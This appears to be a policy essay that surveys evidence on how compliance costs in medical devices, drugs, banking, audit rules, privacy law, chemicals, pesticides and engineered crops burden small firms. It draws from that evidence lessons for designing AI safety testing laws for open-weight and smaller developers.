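Medical devices provide better evidence, because the FDA has relaxed the rules for some types of device but not for similar ones. The agency sorts devices into three classes. Makers of high-risk Class III devices generally need clinical evidence, and getting a device approved costs about $75 million on average. Class II devices usually go through a shorter review, in which the maker shows that the device is equivalent to one already on sale. That costs about $24 million and takes ten months. Makers of Class I devices generally just register their factories. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites both cost figures from a survey of mostly young companies.

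Rogers studied 12 cases in which the FDA moved a type of device from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, and a larger group that moved from Class II to Class I. For each, he compared patents, FDA submissions, prices and injuries with those of similar devices whose class did not change. The timing of the moves was hard to predict; the one for soft contact lenses, for example, took nearly a decade. The reclassified devices and the comparison group had also followed similar trends before the change, which makes it more likely that the rule change caused the later difference.

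| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Up by at least 140% | Up 62%, but uncertain |
| New firms | Up 600% in FDA submissions | Up 72% in patent data |
| Prices of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious injuries | No clear change | Hospitalisations down 61–71% |

The 600% increase started from a low base of one new firm every ten years for each type of device. *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, by Fiedler, an economist at the Brookings Institution, gives absolute numbers from an earlier version of the study. After a move to Class II, companies submitted about 2.3 more new devices a year for each type, but only about 30% of them came from newcomers, so most of the extra competition came from firms that already sold other devices.

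Inexperienced firms still responded most. Rogers ranked firms by how much time they had already spent in FDA reviews. Submissions rose by about 850% among the least experienced quarter and by 50% among the most experienced. The smallest firms also had the largest increase in patents. Size and experience were unrelated in his data, so knowing how to deal with the regulator seems to be an advantage whatever a firm's size.

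Rogers also checked 20 makers of spinal implants that entered the market after a change in 2008. Only one was a subsidiary of another company, and other firms bought just two of them over the next 13 years. The sample is tiny and covers one product, but it suggests that small firms can stay independent when approval is cheap enough for them to complete themselves.

The price result is less certain than the entry result. It covers only 15 types of device, and Rogers used a language model to match them to medical procedures. When human coders did the matching, the estimated fall in price was less than half as large.

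### Why fewer rules did not mean more injuries

The fall in injuries after devices moved to Class I is surprising. Rogers's explanation is that manufacturers lost a legal defence. While the FDA reviewed their devices, they could often answer an injured patient's lawsuit by showing that they had followed the agency's rules. After the review ended, they had to worry more about being sued.

Two findings support this. Large companies, which had more assets to lose, improved safety more than small ones, which could escape a large claim through bankruptcy. A later round of deregulation in 2015, which did not affect companies' legal protection, brought no improvement in safety.

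Moving a device from Class III to Class II left the legal defence in place. Injuries did not clearly change, although the best estimate was that hospitalisations rose by enough to matter. Lighter review is more dangerous when engineers are still discovering how a product can fail. Rogers found that moves from Class III tended to reduce the share of serious injuries only for devices that had existed for more than about 30 years. For moves from Class II, the threshold was 63 years.

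These results apply only to devices that the FDA had judged safe enough for lighter regulation, so they do not show that it should stop testing new and risky ones. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) used differences between European and US device rules to estimate how much testing is best. They found that without any information from regulatory tests, the market would shut down because the risk would be too great. They also estimated that US requirements were close to the best level and that Europe would have gained from more testing before sale. Testing can also help honest newcomers, because buyers have little other reason to trust an unknown company.

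### The cost of going first

*Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) finds that the first company to seek approval for a new type of high-risk device waits about 7.2 months (34%) longer than the companies that follow it. Stern estimates that this delay adds at least 7% to the total cost of bringing the device to market. The first company probably waits longer because the regulator has not yet decided what evidence to require. The novelty of the technology had little to do with the length of the wait. An earlier version of the paper (Stern, 2014) found that approval times fell by about 40% after the FDA published guidance.

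Companies short of money avoided going first. In the earlier version, their share was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. Investors can plan for a fixed bill more easily than for an open-ended argument about what a regulator wants, so clear instructions may help small firms as much as cheaper tests would.

Europe's stricter device rules, which took effect in 2021, have had similar problems. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (2026) puts the median time from application to certificate at 19 to 22 months, based on a voluntary industry survey. Delays before the review begins and between the decision and the certificate make up a considerable share of that time. In interviews for *Navigating Medical Device Certification*, both inventors and the organisations that certify devices said small companies were at a disadvantage. One certifier said larger companies "might have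 whole departments just for regulation".

### Waiving the fee

The FDA charges companies for reviewing their applications, but reduces or waives the fee for small ones. In fiscal year 2025, the fee for a new drug application that needed clinical data was about $4.3 million. A company with fewer than 500 employees could have it waived for its first application. For devices, companies with sales of up to $100 million pay a quarter of the standard fee, and those with sales of up to $30 million pay nothing for their first Class III application.

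These waivers help, but they are small. The standard Class III fee was about $540,000, less than 1% of the $75 million that companies reported spending to get such a device approved. Companies spend nearly all of that money on trials, staff and delays, which the waiver does not cover. An AI law that waived only a regulator's fee would also leave developers' other compliance costs in place.

Makers of generic drugs, which are copies of medicines whose patents have expired, pay an annual fee that depends on how many approved products they have. Since 2017, a company with five or fewer has paid a tenth of the full amount. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) reports that more companies entered the market and prices fell after the law that introduced this scale. These changes cannot be attributed to the fees alone, because the same law also aimed to speed up reviews.

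### Colchicine: a test that created a monopoly

Colchicine is an ancient treatment for gout, a painful joint disease. Several US companies sold cheap colchicine tablets that the FDA had never approved because the drug was older than the approval laws. In 2006, the agency began pressing companies to test such medicines or stop selling them.

One company, URL Pharma, ran the tests. Its main gout trial had 184 patients and found that a low dose worked about as well as the traditional high dose, with far fewer side effects. The company also studied dangerous interactions with other medicines. In 2009, the FDA approved its tablet, Colcrys, and gave the company exclusive rights for three years for treating gout attacks and seven years for a rare inherited fever. URL Pharma sued competitors to get their untested versions off the market, and in 2010 the FDA ordered the remaining makers to stop. The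 price of a tablet rose from about 9 cents to $4.85.

Patients got safer instructions for an old drug, but its price rose far more than the cost of a small trial could explain. URL Pharma could charge so much because the government rewarded its testing with exclusive rights and then removed the competing products. Testing alone would not have raised the price as much. Congress could have paid for the trial directly and let every manufacturer use the result.

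An AI company that passes a safety test gains no exclusive right to sell chatbots, so a testing law would not create this kind of monopoly. But if a law banned all untested models on a certain date, and only a few laboratories had finished their tests, those laboratories would share a temporary one. Regulators could avoid this by letting existing models stay available while their developers waited for a test, unless there was evidence that a particular model was dangerous.

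### How far the comparison with AI holds

Tests for AI hazards are more like the drug safety reviews introduced in 1938 than the effectiveness trials required from 1962. A developer has to show that its model will not help someone make a pathogen, but not that it gives good legal advice. US companies were introducing about 40 new drugs a year when only the safety review was in force.

Britain's introduction of safety reviews in 1963 is an even closer parallel. Grabowski and colleagues estimated that research productivity fell by about 30% at that point, but with only 11 years of data they could not distinguish this from no change. The evidence is weak, but it does not support the idea that a safety review alone does as much damage as the 1962 law did.

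Waiting time is a better reason for concern. The FDA took about seven months to approve a new drug in 1962 and about 27 months by the late 1960s, when it no longer had a deadline. Such a delay would make an open-weight model obsolete, though a drug with many years of patent protection can survive it. The drug record therefore supports giving an AI regulator a firm deadline and enough staff to meet it.

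A drug company can recover the cost of its trials because patents let it charge high prices for years. Exclusive rights would defeat the purpose of publishing weights, so the same testing bill is more likely to stop an open release than a drug. But testing is a much smaller share of the cost of a large AI model than clinical trials are of a drug's.

Small open-weight developers also cannot copy the biotechnology start-ups that sell their discoveries before the expensive trials. A large laboratory that bought a promising model would usually want to keep the weights to itself, so the public would lose the open model even though the developer survived.

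Stern's work on medical devices suggests an advantage for open-weight developers. Closed laboratories are usually ahead, so they would spend months working out with the regulator what counts as adequate evidence, and open developers could then follow the established procedure. Open developers would still face that delay for any test that applies only to published weights, unless the regulator published clear instructions in advance.

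Two arguments for lighter regulation of medicines do not apply well to AI. Peltzman's argument assumed that buyers would abandon products that disappointed them, but the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease did not choose the model that made it possible. Rogers found that the threat of lawsuits could replace some testing, but mainly for companies with enough assets to pay. A university group that publishes a model or a start-up that is nearly out of money has little to lose in court, so a test before release may be the only effective check on them.

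## Evidence from finance and data protection

Researchers studying medicines and devices mostly infer the burden of regulation from what happened to new products. In finance, they have asked firms what compliance costs and compared companies above and below a legal threshold. Small firms usually pay more relative to their size, but the gap is much smaller than it would be if every firm paid the same amount. Across the whole US economy, mid-sized firms bear the heaviest burden, according to one study. In data protection, a strict European law shifted business towards Google and Facebook, but most of that shift disappeared within months.

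### What banks spend on compliance

*Scale Matters* (2016), a St. Louis Fed study by Drew Dahl, Andrew Meyer and Michelle Clark Neely, uses bankers' estimates of what they spent on compliance in 2014. The estimates come from an annual survey of small banks by the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), an association of US state regulators. They cover staff, data processing, accounting and auditing, consulting, and legal costs. Of 974 respondents, the study includes 469 commercial banks that had assets of up to $10 billion, reported some compliance spending and could be matched to other financial data.

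Banks with assets below $100 million spent an average of $163,800 on compliance, or 8.7% of their noninterest expenses (running costs such as salaries). Banks with assets of $1 billion to $10 billion spent an average of $1.8 million, or 2.9%.

These averages imply that the larger banks had about 33 times the running costs of the smallest ones. If compliance were a purely fixed cost, its share of expenses would have been about 33 times as high at the smallest banks. It was actually three times as high, because the larger banks spent 11 times as much on compliance. Much of the compliance work evidently grows with the size of the bank, but more slowly.

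The economists found no sign that the larger banks spent less because they complied less well. They checked supervisors' confidential ratings of each bank's management, and if anything, more of the larger banks had top ratings.

The St. Louis Fed economists acknowledge that small banks may exaggerate their costs in the hope of relief, and that the banks that answered the survey may not be typical. A follow-up covering 2014 to 2016 found a smaller gap, with compliance taking nearly 10% of expenses at the smallest banks and just over 5% at the largest, according to CSBS's *Smaller banks have greater compliance burden, according to St. Louis Fed Report*. Staff time is the biggest cost and the hardest to measure. The follow-up's example, quoted in Banking Exchange's *REG Burden Hits Small Hardest*, is a loan officer whose hours are difficult to divide between filling out compliance forms and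 finding new customers.

*Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?* (Siems, 2025) has the longest record, with ten years of data from the same survey. Each year, about a tenth of US banks estimated how much of their spending in each category went to compliance. The table gives the lowest and highest yearly averages.

| Category of spending | Share spent on compliance, smallest quarter of banks | Share spent on compliance, largest quarter of banks |
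|---|---|---|
| Staff | 11.0–15.5% | 5.6–9.6% |
| Data processing | 16.5–22.4% | 10.1–14.0% |
| Legal | 16.8–31.1% | 13.7–20.8% |
| Accounting and auditing | 41.2–49.9% | 25.7–39.9% |
| Consulting | 49.2–63.7% | 18.8–30.3% |

The gap was statistically significant in every year for staff, data processing and consulting, but in only one year for legal costs. The pattern is too consistent to dismiss, even though CSBS, which employs Siems, campaigns for lighter rules for small banks.

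These surveys compare small banks with slightly larger but still small ones. In 2024, a bank needed only $922 million in assets to be in the largest quarter, and none of the surveys covers the biggest Wall Street banks. They are therefore a poor guide to the difference between an AI start-up and a company with Anthropic's revenue.

### Why new banks almost disappeared

Compliance costs could do more damage by discouraging new firms than by burdening existing ones. An average of 185 new banks opened in the United States each year from 1960 to 2006. The average from 2010 to 2024 was below seven, according to *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* (Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, 2026). Many bankers and politicians blamed the decline on the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform Congress passed in 2010 after the banking crisis.

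The rival explanation is that the Federal Reserve had cut interest rates almost to zero. A new bank has no older loans still earning higher rates, and it keeps much of its money in short-term reserves. Adams and Gramlich (2014), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, found a correlation of 0.92 between the Fed's rate and new banks' interest margins, compared with 0.27 for large established banks.

Adams and Gramlich used data on US counties to model where and when new banks opened. Their model predicted 136 new banks for 2006. With the interest rates and local economies of 2013, but no change in regulation, it predicted 34, a fall of 75%. With the good conditions of 2006 and everything else that had changed by 2010, it predicted nine, a fall of 94%.

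The two percentages add up to more than 100 because a founder can have two reasons not to open a bank, each enough on its own. The 94% also includes effects other than regulation, since investors became warier of risk at about the same time. Adams and Gramlich conclude that the new rules on their own could have caused anything from none of the decline to nearly all of it. They also point out that existing banks' expansion into new areas fell sharply, and that rules aimed only at new banks cannot explain that drop.

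Interest rates later rose above 5%, yet only nine new banks opened in 2023, which counts against low rates as the main explanation for the continuing shortage. Jones and colleagues favour technology instead. A bank can now serve a distant town through an app, so there is less room for a new local one. Their model, which covers 1960 to 2023, predicts 182 new banks in an average year. It predicts 88 fewer with a typical increase in computing investment, 57 fewer with a typical increase in the capital a new bank must raise, and 34 fewer with a typical increase in the number of pages of federal regulation.

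Jones and colleagues count required capital as regulation, and their model multiplies effects together, so the two regulatory changes combined would remove about 80 banks, almost as many as technology. The technology estimate is also fragile. Computing investment has risen for decades, so its estimated effect could reflect other slow changes, and that effect stops being statistically significant when the model includes online banking use.

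The formation of new banks has begun to recover under friendlier regulators. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency approved no new national banks in 2024, seven in 2025 and 14 by early August 2026, according to its *De Novo Bank Charters* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that applications to open traditional community banks are also rising as the federal deposit insurer takes a more flexible approach. The numbers remain far below the 101 approvals of 1997, so regulation probably explains some but not most of the shortage.

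The most useful detail for the comparison with AI is how much money a founder needs before opening a bank. Adams and Gramlich put the median state filing fee at $3,000 and the median capital requirement at $1.5 million, though New York may require more than $30 million for a bank in New York City. As with medical devices, meeting the conditions for a permit costs much more than the permit itself.

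### An audit rule with a size limit

After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 requires managers to assess their company's internal controls every year, and an outside auditor must then give an opinion on them. Internal controls are the checks a company uses to catch errors and fraud in its accounts. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, explains that the auditor requirement applies mainly to companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by public investors) of at least $75 million.

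The second duty resembles the independent audits in some AI bills. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* describes an early GAO report on audit fees, which found that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 for every $100 of revenue, while those worth over $1 billion paid 13 cents. Regulators had postponed section 404 for small companies until 2007, so most of that gap must come from the ordinary audit that every listed company needs, which is expensive for a small firm under any law.

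Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, isolated the rule's effect by comparing companies just above and just below the $75 million cut-off. A company with a float of $76 million is much like one with $74 million, but only the larger had to comply at first, so the rule is the likely cause of any later divergence in their accounts, costs and share prices. Iliev found that the rule made companies report their earnings more cautiously, as Congress had intended, but also imposed costs. On balance, it reduced the market value of small firms.

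More recent costs look moderate. In GAO's sample, companies that lost their exemption paid a median of $219,000 more in audit fees that year, an increase of 13%. That is less than the $300,000 or more that a basic AI audit might cost, partly because these companies already had an auditor who knew their accounts. A young AI developer hiring its first outside evaluator would not have that advantage.

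It is harder to establish whether the rule was worth its cost. GAO studied 100 companies that had to correct their published accounts. Among those exempt from the outside check, 73% reported serious weaknesses in their controls, compared with 59% of the others. The sample is too small and selective to prove much. Coates and Srinivasan conclude in *SOX after Ten Years* that financial reporting seems to have improved after the Act, but that research has not settled whether the Act caused the improvement or benefited society on balance.

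A fall in a developer's share price would be even weaker evidence against an AI safety test than against section 404. Shareholders benefit from honest accounts, so their losses suggest that section 404 cost small companies more than it gave them. An AI test mainly protects people who own no shares in the developer, so the share price would not reflect most of the test's benefit.

### Companies that stay below the line

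A size limit spares small firms, but it also gives them a reason to stay below it. If 100 companies would normally have a float just under $75 million and 130 do, the extra 30 are probably avoiding the rule. Economists call this bunching and can use it to estimate what compliance costs. A company that gives up $1 million of value to stay below the limit must expect compliance to cost at least that much.

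Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, applied this method to disclosure and governance rules that start at particular levels of public float. They found clear bunching and estimated that the rules together cost the median listed company 4.1% of its market value. Bunching at the $75 million limit was modest and seems to have faded after 2010, so the distortion may now be smaller.

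Companies can sometimes stay under the limit without growing less. Weber and Yang (2016), in *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values*, found that among companies near the limit, those below it made more use of leases and preferred stock, a type of share that does not count towards the float. This let them keep investing, but they chose their financial structure partly to avoid an auditor.

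AI developers could respond to coverage thresholds in the same way. A revenue threshold is unlikely to make many of them limit their growth, because a company earning $490 million would have little reason to turn down $50 million in sales to avoid a $2 million testing bill. A compute threshold is easier to avoid, because a developer can train its model for slightly less time, or train it on a stronger model's answers, with little loss of ability. Capable models could then cluster just below the threshold and go untested, regardless of how dangerous they are.

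Ewens and colleagues found that regulatory costs affect a private company's decision to go public more than a listed company's decision to leave the market. In a shorter account of the work, they suggest that some of these costs are "irreversible and upfront". A company that has already paid them cannot recover them by leaving. Even so, regulation explains only a small part of the long decline in the number of listed US companies.

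### The burden on mid-sized firms

Banks and listed companies are unusual businesses, but *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) covers the whole economy. It uses data on the jobs in each workplace and the tasks each job involves to estimate the share of a firm's wage bill that pays for compliance work. From 2002 to 2014, the average share was between 1.34% and 3.33%, depending on how broadly compliance work was defined. In 2014, wages for this work totaled up to $239 billion.

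In the published version, Trebbi and Zhang report that the compliance share rises with firm size, peaks at around 500 employees and then falls. The peak is about 47% higher than the share at the smallest firms. If compliance were mainly a fixed cost, the smallest firms should instead have the highest share.

This is probably because lawmakers exempt small firms from many rules. A firm loses these exemptions as it grows, and only later becomes large enough to spread the cost. Banking has fewer such exemptions, which may be why the smallest banks do worst.

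The method probably misses some compliance work at small firms, because an owner who fills in forms may appear in the data as a manager. The estimates also leave out work that firms pay outsiders to do. Trebbi and colleagues cite industry surveys in which outside advisers account for 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, so this omission is minor for most firms. But these are sector averages, and the smallest firms may rely on advisers more.

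The mid-sized peak matters for AI because the US frontier laws exempt small developers in much the same way. A developer that had just outgrown the exemptions, with a serious model and a few hundred staff, would be in the worst position. It would also be the kind of competitor a closed laboratory has most reason to fear. A testing rule can therefore still protect the leading laboratories, even if it fairly exempts universities and young start-ups.

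### Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It restricts what companies may do with personal data and often requires them to get consent. Small companies get few exemptions, and fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover.

Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker (2015), in *Privacy Regulation and Market Structure*, had already worked out why such a law might favour large firms. In their model, users find it a nuisance to give consent and must do so once for each company. A company offering ten services needs to ask only once, while ten specialists must each ask. Some users will stay with the larger company even when a specialist's service is better, because the improvement is not worth the trouble of consenting again.

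A specialist that charges for its service can cut its price to make up for the nuisance, but a free service cannot. The damage to competition is therefore greatest where products are free, as on much of the internet. Open-weight models are also free, so if a law made people prove their identity before downloading one, its publisher would have no price to cut, while a closed laboratory could check each customer once and then offer all its models.

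*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the companies that supply more than 27,000 popular websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar tools. One week after the GDPR took effect, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the big suppliers, so a standard index of market concentration rose by 17%. Most of that increase came from suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gaining market share.

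A plausible cause of this increase is that the GDPR can make a website answerable for what its suppliers do with data, which makes a well-known supplier feel safer. The consent forms in the earlier theory did not cause it. If a law made businesses that build on AI liable for a model's failures, many could likewise choose a well-known laboratory's model over an obscure open one, even if the open model had passed the same tests.

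By the end of 2018, total use of suppliers and overall concentration had returned to about their earlier levels. The effect lasted only in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. Websites may have cut back in a panic and relaxed when few fines followed. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) also found that Google gained market share, but it followed websites for only six months after the law took effect, so it could not show how long the gain lasted.

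*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. The study largely compares the periods before and after the GDPR, so other causes, including Google's own rules for its store, could explain some of the change.

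Developers cannot reliably predict which apps will succeed, so a market with half as many attempts will also have fewer hits, even though many of the lost apps probably had few users. Janssen and colleagues estimate that the law would eventually reduce the benefit people get from apps by about a third. Losing small publishers of open models could also matter, even if their current models threaten nobody, because some of them might have produced a strong competitor later.

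Later work has found lasting costs too. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used records from a large cloud computing company and found that, two years after the GDPR took effect, European firms were storing 26% less data than comparable US firms. The law had an effect similar to a 20% rise in the price of data. A firm bears this cost on every unit of data it uses, unlike the cost of a test, which it pays once.

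### Continuing duties and tests before release

Most of these figures measure ongoing work. In a recent survey of small banks, 24.9% of compliance costs came from anti-money-laundering work and 22.5% from consumer protection, according to American Banker's *Community bankers say regulations no longer such big concern*. A bank has these duties for as long as it has customers. The section 404 audit is also annual, and GAO found that fees levelled off after the first year instead of falling back.

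In AI, the closest equivalents are repeated audits, yearly reviews of safety frameworks and user monitoring. Closed laboratories, and perhaps hosts, have to monitor users, but publishers of open weights do not. The bank surveys are therefore better evidence of how rules for hosts would affect competition than of the effect of a single test before release.

Opening a bank and listing on a stock exchange are better comparisons for that test, because the firm must satisfy a regulator before it can begin. Evidence from both suggests that upfront costs deter newcomers more than they burden existing firms, but it doesn't show that these costs were the main reason newcomers stayed away. Testing also recurs with every major model, so a laboratory that publishes four a year pays for it almost continuously, while a university group that publishes one every two years pays only occasionally.

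## Evidence from chemicals, pesticides and engineered crops

Companies that sell the same chemical can rely on the same safety tests, whereas a bank cannot meet its legal duties with another bank's paperwork. The EU requires chemical companies to share test data, which has kept the cost per company moderate, although small firms still lost more products than large ones. Pesticides and engineered crops cost far more to test. Testing has favoured large companies in pesticides and made it hard for universities to bring engineered crops to market.

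### No data, no market

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, came into force in 2007. It requires any company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year to register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply data on its hazards. The European Ombudsman says the law shifted the burden of proof from regulators to industry, and sums up the principle as "no data, no market". ECHA checks that the file is complete, but it usually does not judge the data before sales begin.

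The more of a chemical a company sells, the more data it must supply. Between one and ten tonnes, the company mainly needs basic physical measurements and short tests, such as one for skin irritation. The requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes, and the largest files can include long animal studies of fertility and development. Chemicals already on the market could stay there until a deadline, which was 2010 for the highest tonnages, 2013 for the middle band and 2018 for the rest.

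Companies registering the same chemical normally submit one joint file. Typically one leads the work and the others buy a "letter of access", which entitles them to rely on the data. Each has to pay only for the data its own tonnage requires. The original proposal for REACH did not include compulsory sharing.

### What registration cost

The European Commission's *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018) estimates that the first two deadlines cost industry €2.3 billion to €2.6 billion, compared with a forecast of €1.7 billion. Companies replaced fewer laboratory tests with computer predictions than expected, and the forecast had left out the administrative costs of sharing data.

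For the 2013 deadline, the average cost was about €153,000 per chemical and €69,000 per registrant, which implies that slightly more than two companies shared the cost of each chemical. Individual costs ranged from €543 to €666,000. These estimates are rough because they rest on only 86 survey responses.

The same survey gives average costs per chemical for each registrant, by size of company.

| Tonnes per year | Small and medium-sized companies | Large companies |
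|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 | €86,733 | €80,619 |
| 100–1,000 | €63,723 | €88,603 |
| 10–100 | €73,250 | €69,839 |

The European Commission concludes that smaller companies paid 5–25% more than larger ones at the 2013 registration deadline, but its own averages show them paying 28% less in the 100–1,000 tonne band, the one that had to register that year. The safest reading is that size made little difference to the bill. The burden was still unequal, because a similar bill takes a larger share of a small company's revenue.

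Lower fees did little to close this gap. ECHA's fee made up about 14% of the cost of registering in 2013, so a further 5% reduction for smaller companies saved them at most about 1% of the total. A quarter of those surveyed had never heard of the reduction.

Good data probably costs more than any of these figures suggest, because ECHA found more than half of the registration files it examined non-compliant. The law required it to check only 5% of files, so a company could save money by submitting a poor one and hoping it went unchecked. AI laws that let developers choose and run their own tests create the same incentive.

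### Withdrawn chemicals and disputed bills

Nearly a third of companies said registration costs had caused the withdrawal of a chemical they made or used. After the 2013 deadline, 36% of smaller companies reported withdrawals, compared with 25% of large ones. Some small firms closed a line of business or shut down, though the Commission does not say how many.

Most of the chemicals withdrawn for economic reasons were speciality products with low sales and profit margins. The European Commission found no evidence of major harm across the EU. About 195 new chemicals still reached the market each year, and ECHA saw no sign that REACH had slowed the earlier trend.

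Large companies do not seem to have gained much from their competitors' difficulties. Although 22% of small firms in a separate survey named loss of business to big companies as an important indirect cost, only about a fifth of companies raised their prices after the 2013 deadline, and most absorbed the expense. If REACH had weakened competition enough to benefit the remaining firms, price increases should have been more common. A few niches could still have been left with a single supplier, which averages would not show.

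Small Italian dye manufacturers complained that they could not afford letters of access. Some sell hundreds of dyes in small volumes and must register each one. ECHA helped them use "read-across", which means predicting a chemical's hazards from data on a similar one.

Letters of access also caused disputes because buyers could not easily tell what they were paying for. Companies that had already tested a chemical received money from later registrants, and a high price could keep a competitor out. Since January 2016, companies have had to itemise the cost of each study and separate it from administrative costs. The European Commission expected this to benefit smaller companies considerably, but in 2018 it could not yet measure the effect. Its *REACH* page also lists a 2019 regulation on data sharing after the last registration deadline. The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible'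 chemical risks with new regulatory factor* (2026) reports that no major changes to REACH are likely soon.

### What AI developers could share

A chemical has the same properties whoever makes it, so one set of test results can serve every seller. Sharing test methods would save AI laboratories some work, but each would still have to test its own models because models from different laboratories behave differently.

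But every company that hosts a particular open-weight model runs the same weights, so a law could require one safety file per model and make every company that earns money from hosting it buy a letter of access. Hosts could then no longer wait for somebody else to pay. The charge should depend on each host's revenue, or a small host would pay as much as Amazon. The publisher would still need money before release, when no hosts exist to share the bill, so a public loan or grant might have to cover the first test.

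Read-across resembles reusing an original model's test results for a derivative. ECHA often found that companies had not properly justified their read-across predictions, especially when they concluded that a hazard was absent. A developer who wants to skip testing a derivative should therefore at least have to show that the changes are unlikely to matter.

Tonnage is a reasonable proxy for the danger of a chemical because more of the chemical usually means more exposure, but AI has no good equivalent. A publisher of open weights cannot count the copies in use, and one malicious user is enough to make a model that can help design a pathogen dangerous. That is a reason to base AI thresholds on capability, even though capability is harder to measure than tonnage.

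Exempting small producers also reduces the benefits of regulation. One study for the Commission estimated that registering chemicals sold in quantities of one to ten tonnes brings about €10 of benefits for every €1 of cost. The ratio is uncertain because health benefits are hard to attribute to one law, but it shows why legislators did not exempt small producers entirely.

### The American approach

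Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. The company must submit the safety data it already has, but it doesn't have to run a standard set of tests. The EPA can demand more information or restrict the chemical. Since 2016, the agency has also had to rule on each new chemical's risks before manufacture can begin.

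This is easier for a newcomer with no laboratory, but it gives the company little reason to look for hazards. The 1976 Act also left tens of thousands of older chemicals on sale without requiring tests, which gave them an advantage over new ones. REACH treats competitors more evenly, because old chemicals eventually have to meet the same data requirements. An AI law that covered only new models would also favour existing ones, but for a much shorter time, since models become outdated within months.

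A study cited by the European Commission found that the cost of putting a new chemical on the EU market under REACH was in the middle of the range for the EU, the United States, Canada, China, Japan and South Korea. A standard list of tests does not necessarily cost more than having the regulator request data case by case.

US state laws on frontier AI resemble the American chemicals law because they set no required tests, while the EU's AI Act is closer to REACH.

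### Pesticides

Regulators demand much more evidence for pesticides than for most chemicals, because pesticides are meant to be poisonous and farmers spread them on food. *Innovation and Regulation in the Pesticide Industry* (Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo) used a regression model to estimate how regulatory costs affected the number and toxicity of new pesticides in the United States. It found that a 10% increase in those costs, or about $1.5 million per pesticide, led to 5% fewer new products.

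Regulation also encouraged companies to develop pesticides with fewer toxic side effects. The fall in the number of products overstates the loss to the public, because some of the missing pesticides would have been more harmful. Peltzman found little sign of such a benefit in medicines after 1962.

In a report for the US Department of Agriculture, *Regulation, Innovation, and Market Structure in the U.S. Pesticide Industry*, Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo conclude that regulation favoured large firms over small ones. Statistical estimates of the number of companies support this conclusion, using two-stage least squares, a method for separating cause from effect when two things may influence each other. Higher research and regulatory costs hurt small innovative companies more than large ones, and foreign companies expanded in the US market. The industry's stage of growth and farmers' demand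 also affected the number of innovative companies.

Pesticide companies also abandoned minor crops, such as some herbs and unusual vegetables, which are grown on too little land to repay the cost of testing. The US government reduced this effect through IR-4, a public programme that pays for much of the research needed to approve pesticides for these crops.

Specialised AI models could disappear for the same reason. A version of an open model adapted to a rare language or a narrow branch of medicine might have a few hundred users and no revenue. If every derivative needed a full assessment, developers would probably drop these versions first.

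### Engineered crops

Engineered crops are a closer parallel to non-profit AI, because universities and public institutes develop some of them to give away. Companies had long complained about the cost of approval, but *Compliance Costs for Regulatory Approval of New Biotech Crops* (Kalaitzandonakes, Alston and Bradford, 2006) noted that nobody had properly measured it.

In follow-up work, they found that total costs varied widely between developers. ISAAA's *Compliance Costs for Regulatory Approval of New Biotech Crops* (2007) attributes this partly to developers' different expectations about which field trials and laboratory studies would satisfy regulators in each country. A cautious developer could spend heavily on tests that turned out to be unnecessary.

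AgBioWorld, a site that campaigns for engineered crops, gives company estimates of $7 million to $15 million for getting a new type of insect-resistant maize approved for growing in three countries and for sale in their main export markets. Its rule of thumb is that approval accounts for about half of the money invested in developing a crop. Companies that want lighter rules have a reason to quote high figures. *A meta analysis of GM crops regulatory approval costs* (2023) also finds that estimates depend significantly on the crop, the market and the way researchers measure cost.

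Most university departments cannot afford even the lower figure. Big seed companies have regulatory departments that do almost all of this work, and they can recover the money from seed sales. A public institute developing a crop for poor farmers has no such department and cannot recover the money through sales.

Public researchers have occasionally won approval for engineered crops. University and government scientists did so in the US in the 1990s with a virus-resistant papaya. Golden Rice, which public researchers designed to supply vitamin A and which small farmers could grow without a licence fee, took much longer. Its inventors announced it in 2000, and the Philippines first approved commercial planting in 2021. Breeding problems and political opposition caused some of that delay, so its length doesn't show how much time testing added.

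Delay can cost more than compliance. Estimates for engineered crops in the Philippines put the direct cost of regulation at about the cost of the research or less, and the cost of even a fairly short delay in release above both.

Some countries have since exempted certain gene-edited crops that contain no foreign DNA. Economic modelling suggests that a crop regulated as fully genetically modified needs more than twice as much annual revenue to break even as an exempt crop. The modelling covers hypothetical projects, so it does not show that universities have released more crops since the exemptions.

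A non-profit such as AI2 would face the same difficulty as a crop institute if it had to test a powerful model, but the testing would probably cost less, and most current laws exempt developers of this size. The evidence from engineered crops is therefore mainly a reason for caution about removing those exemptions without providing public money.

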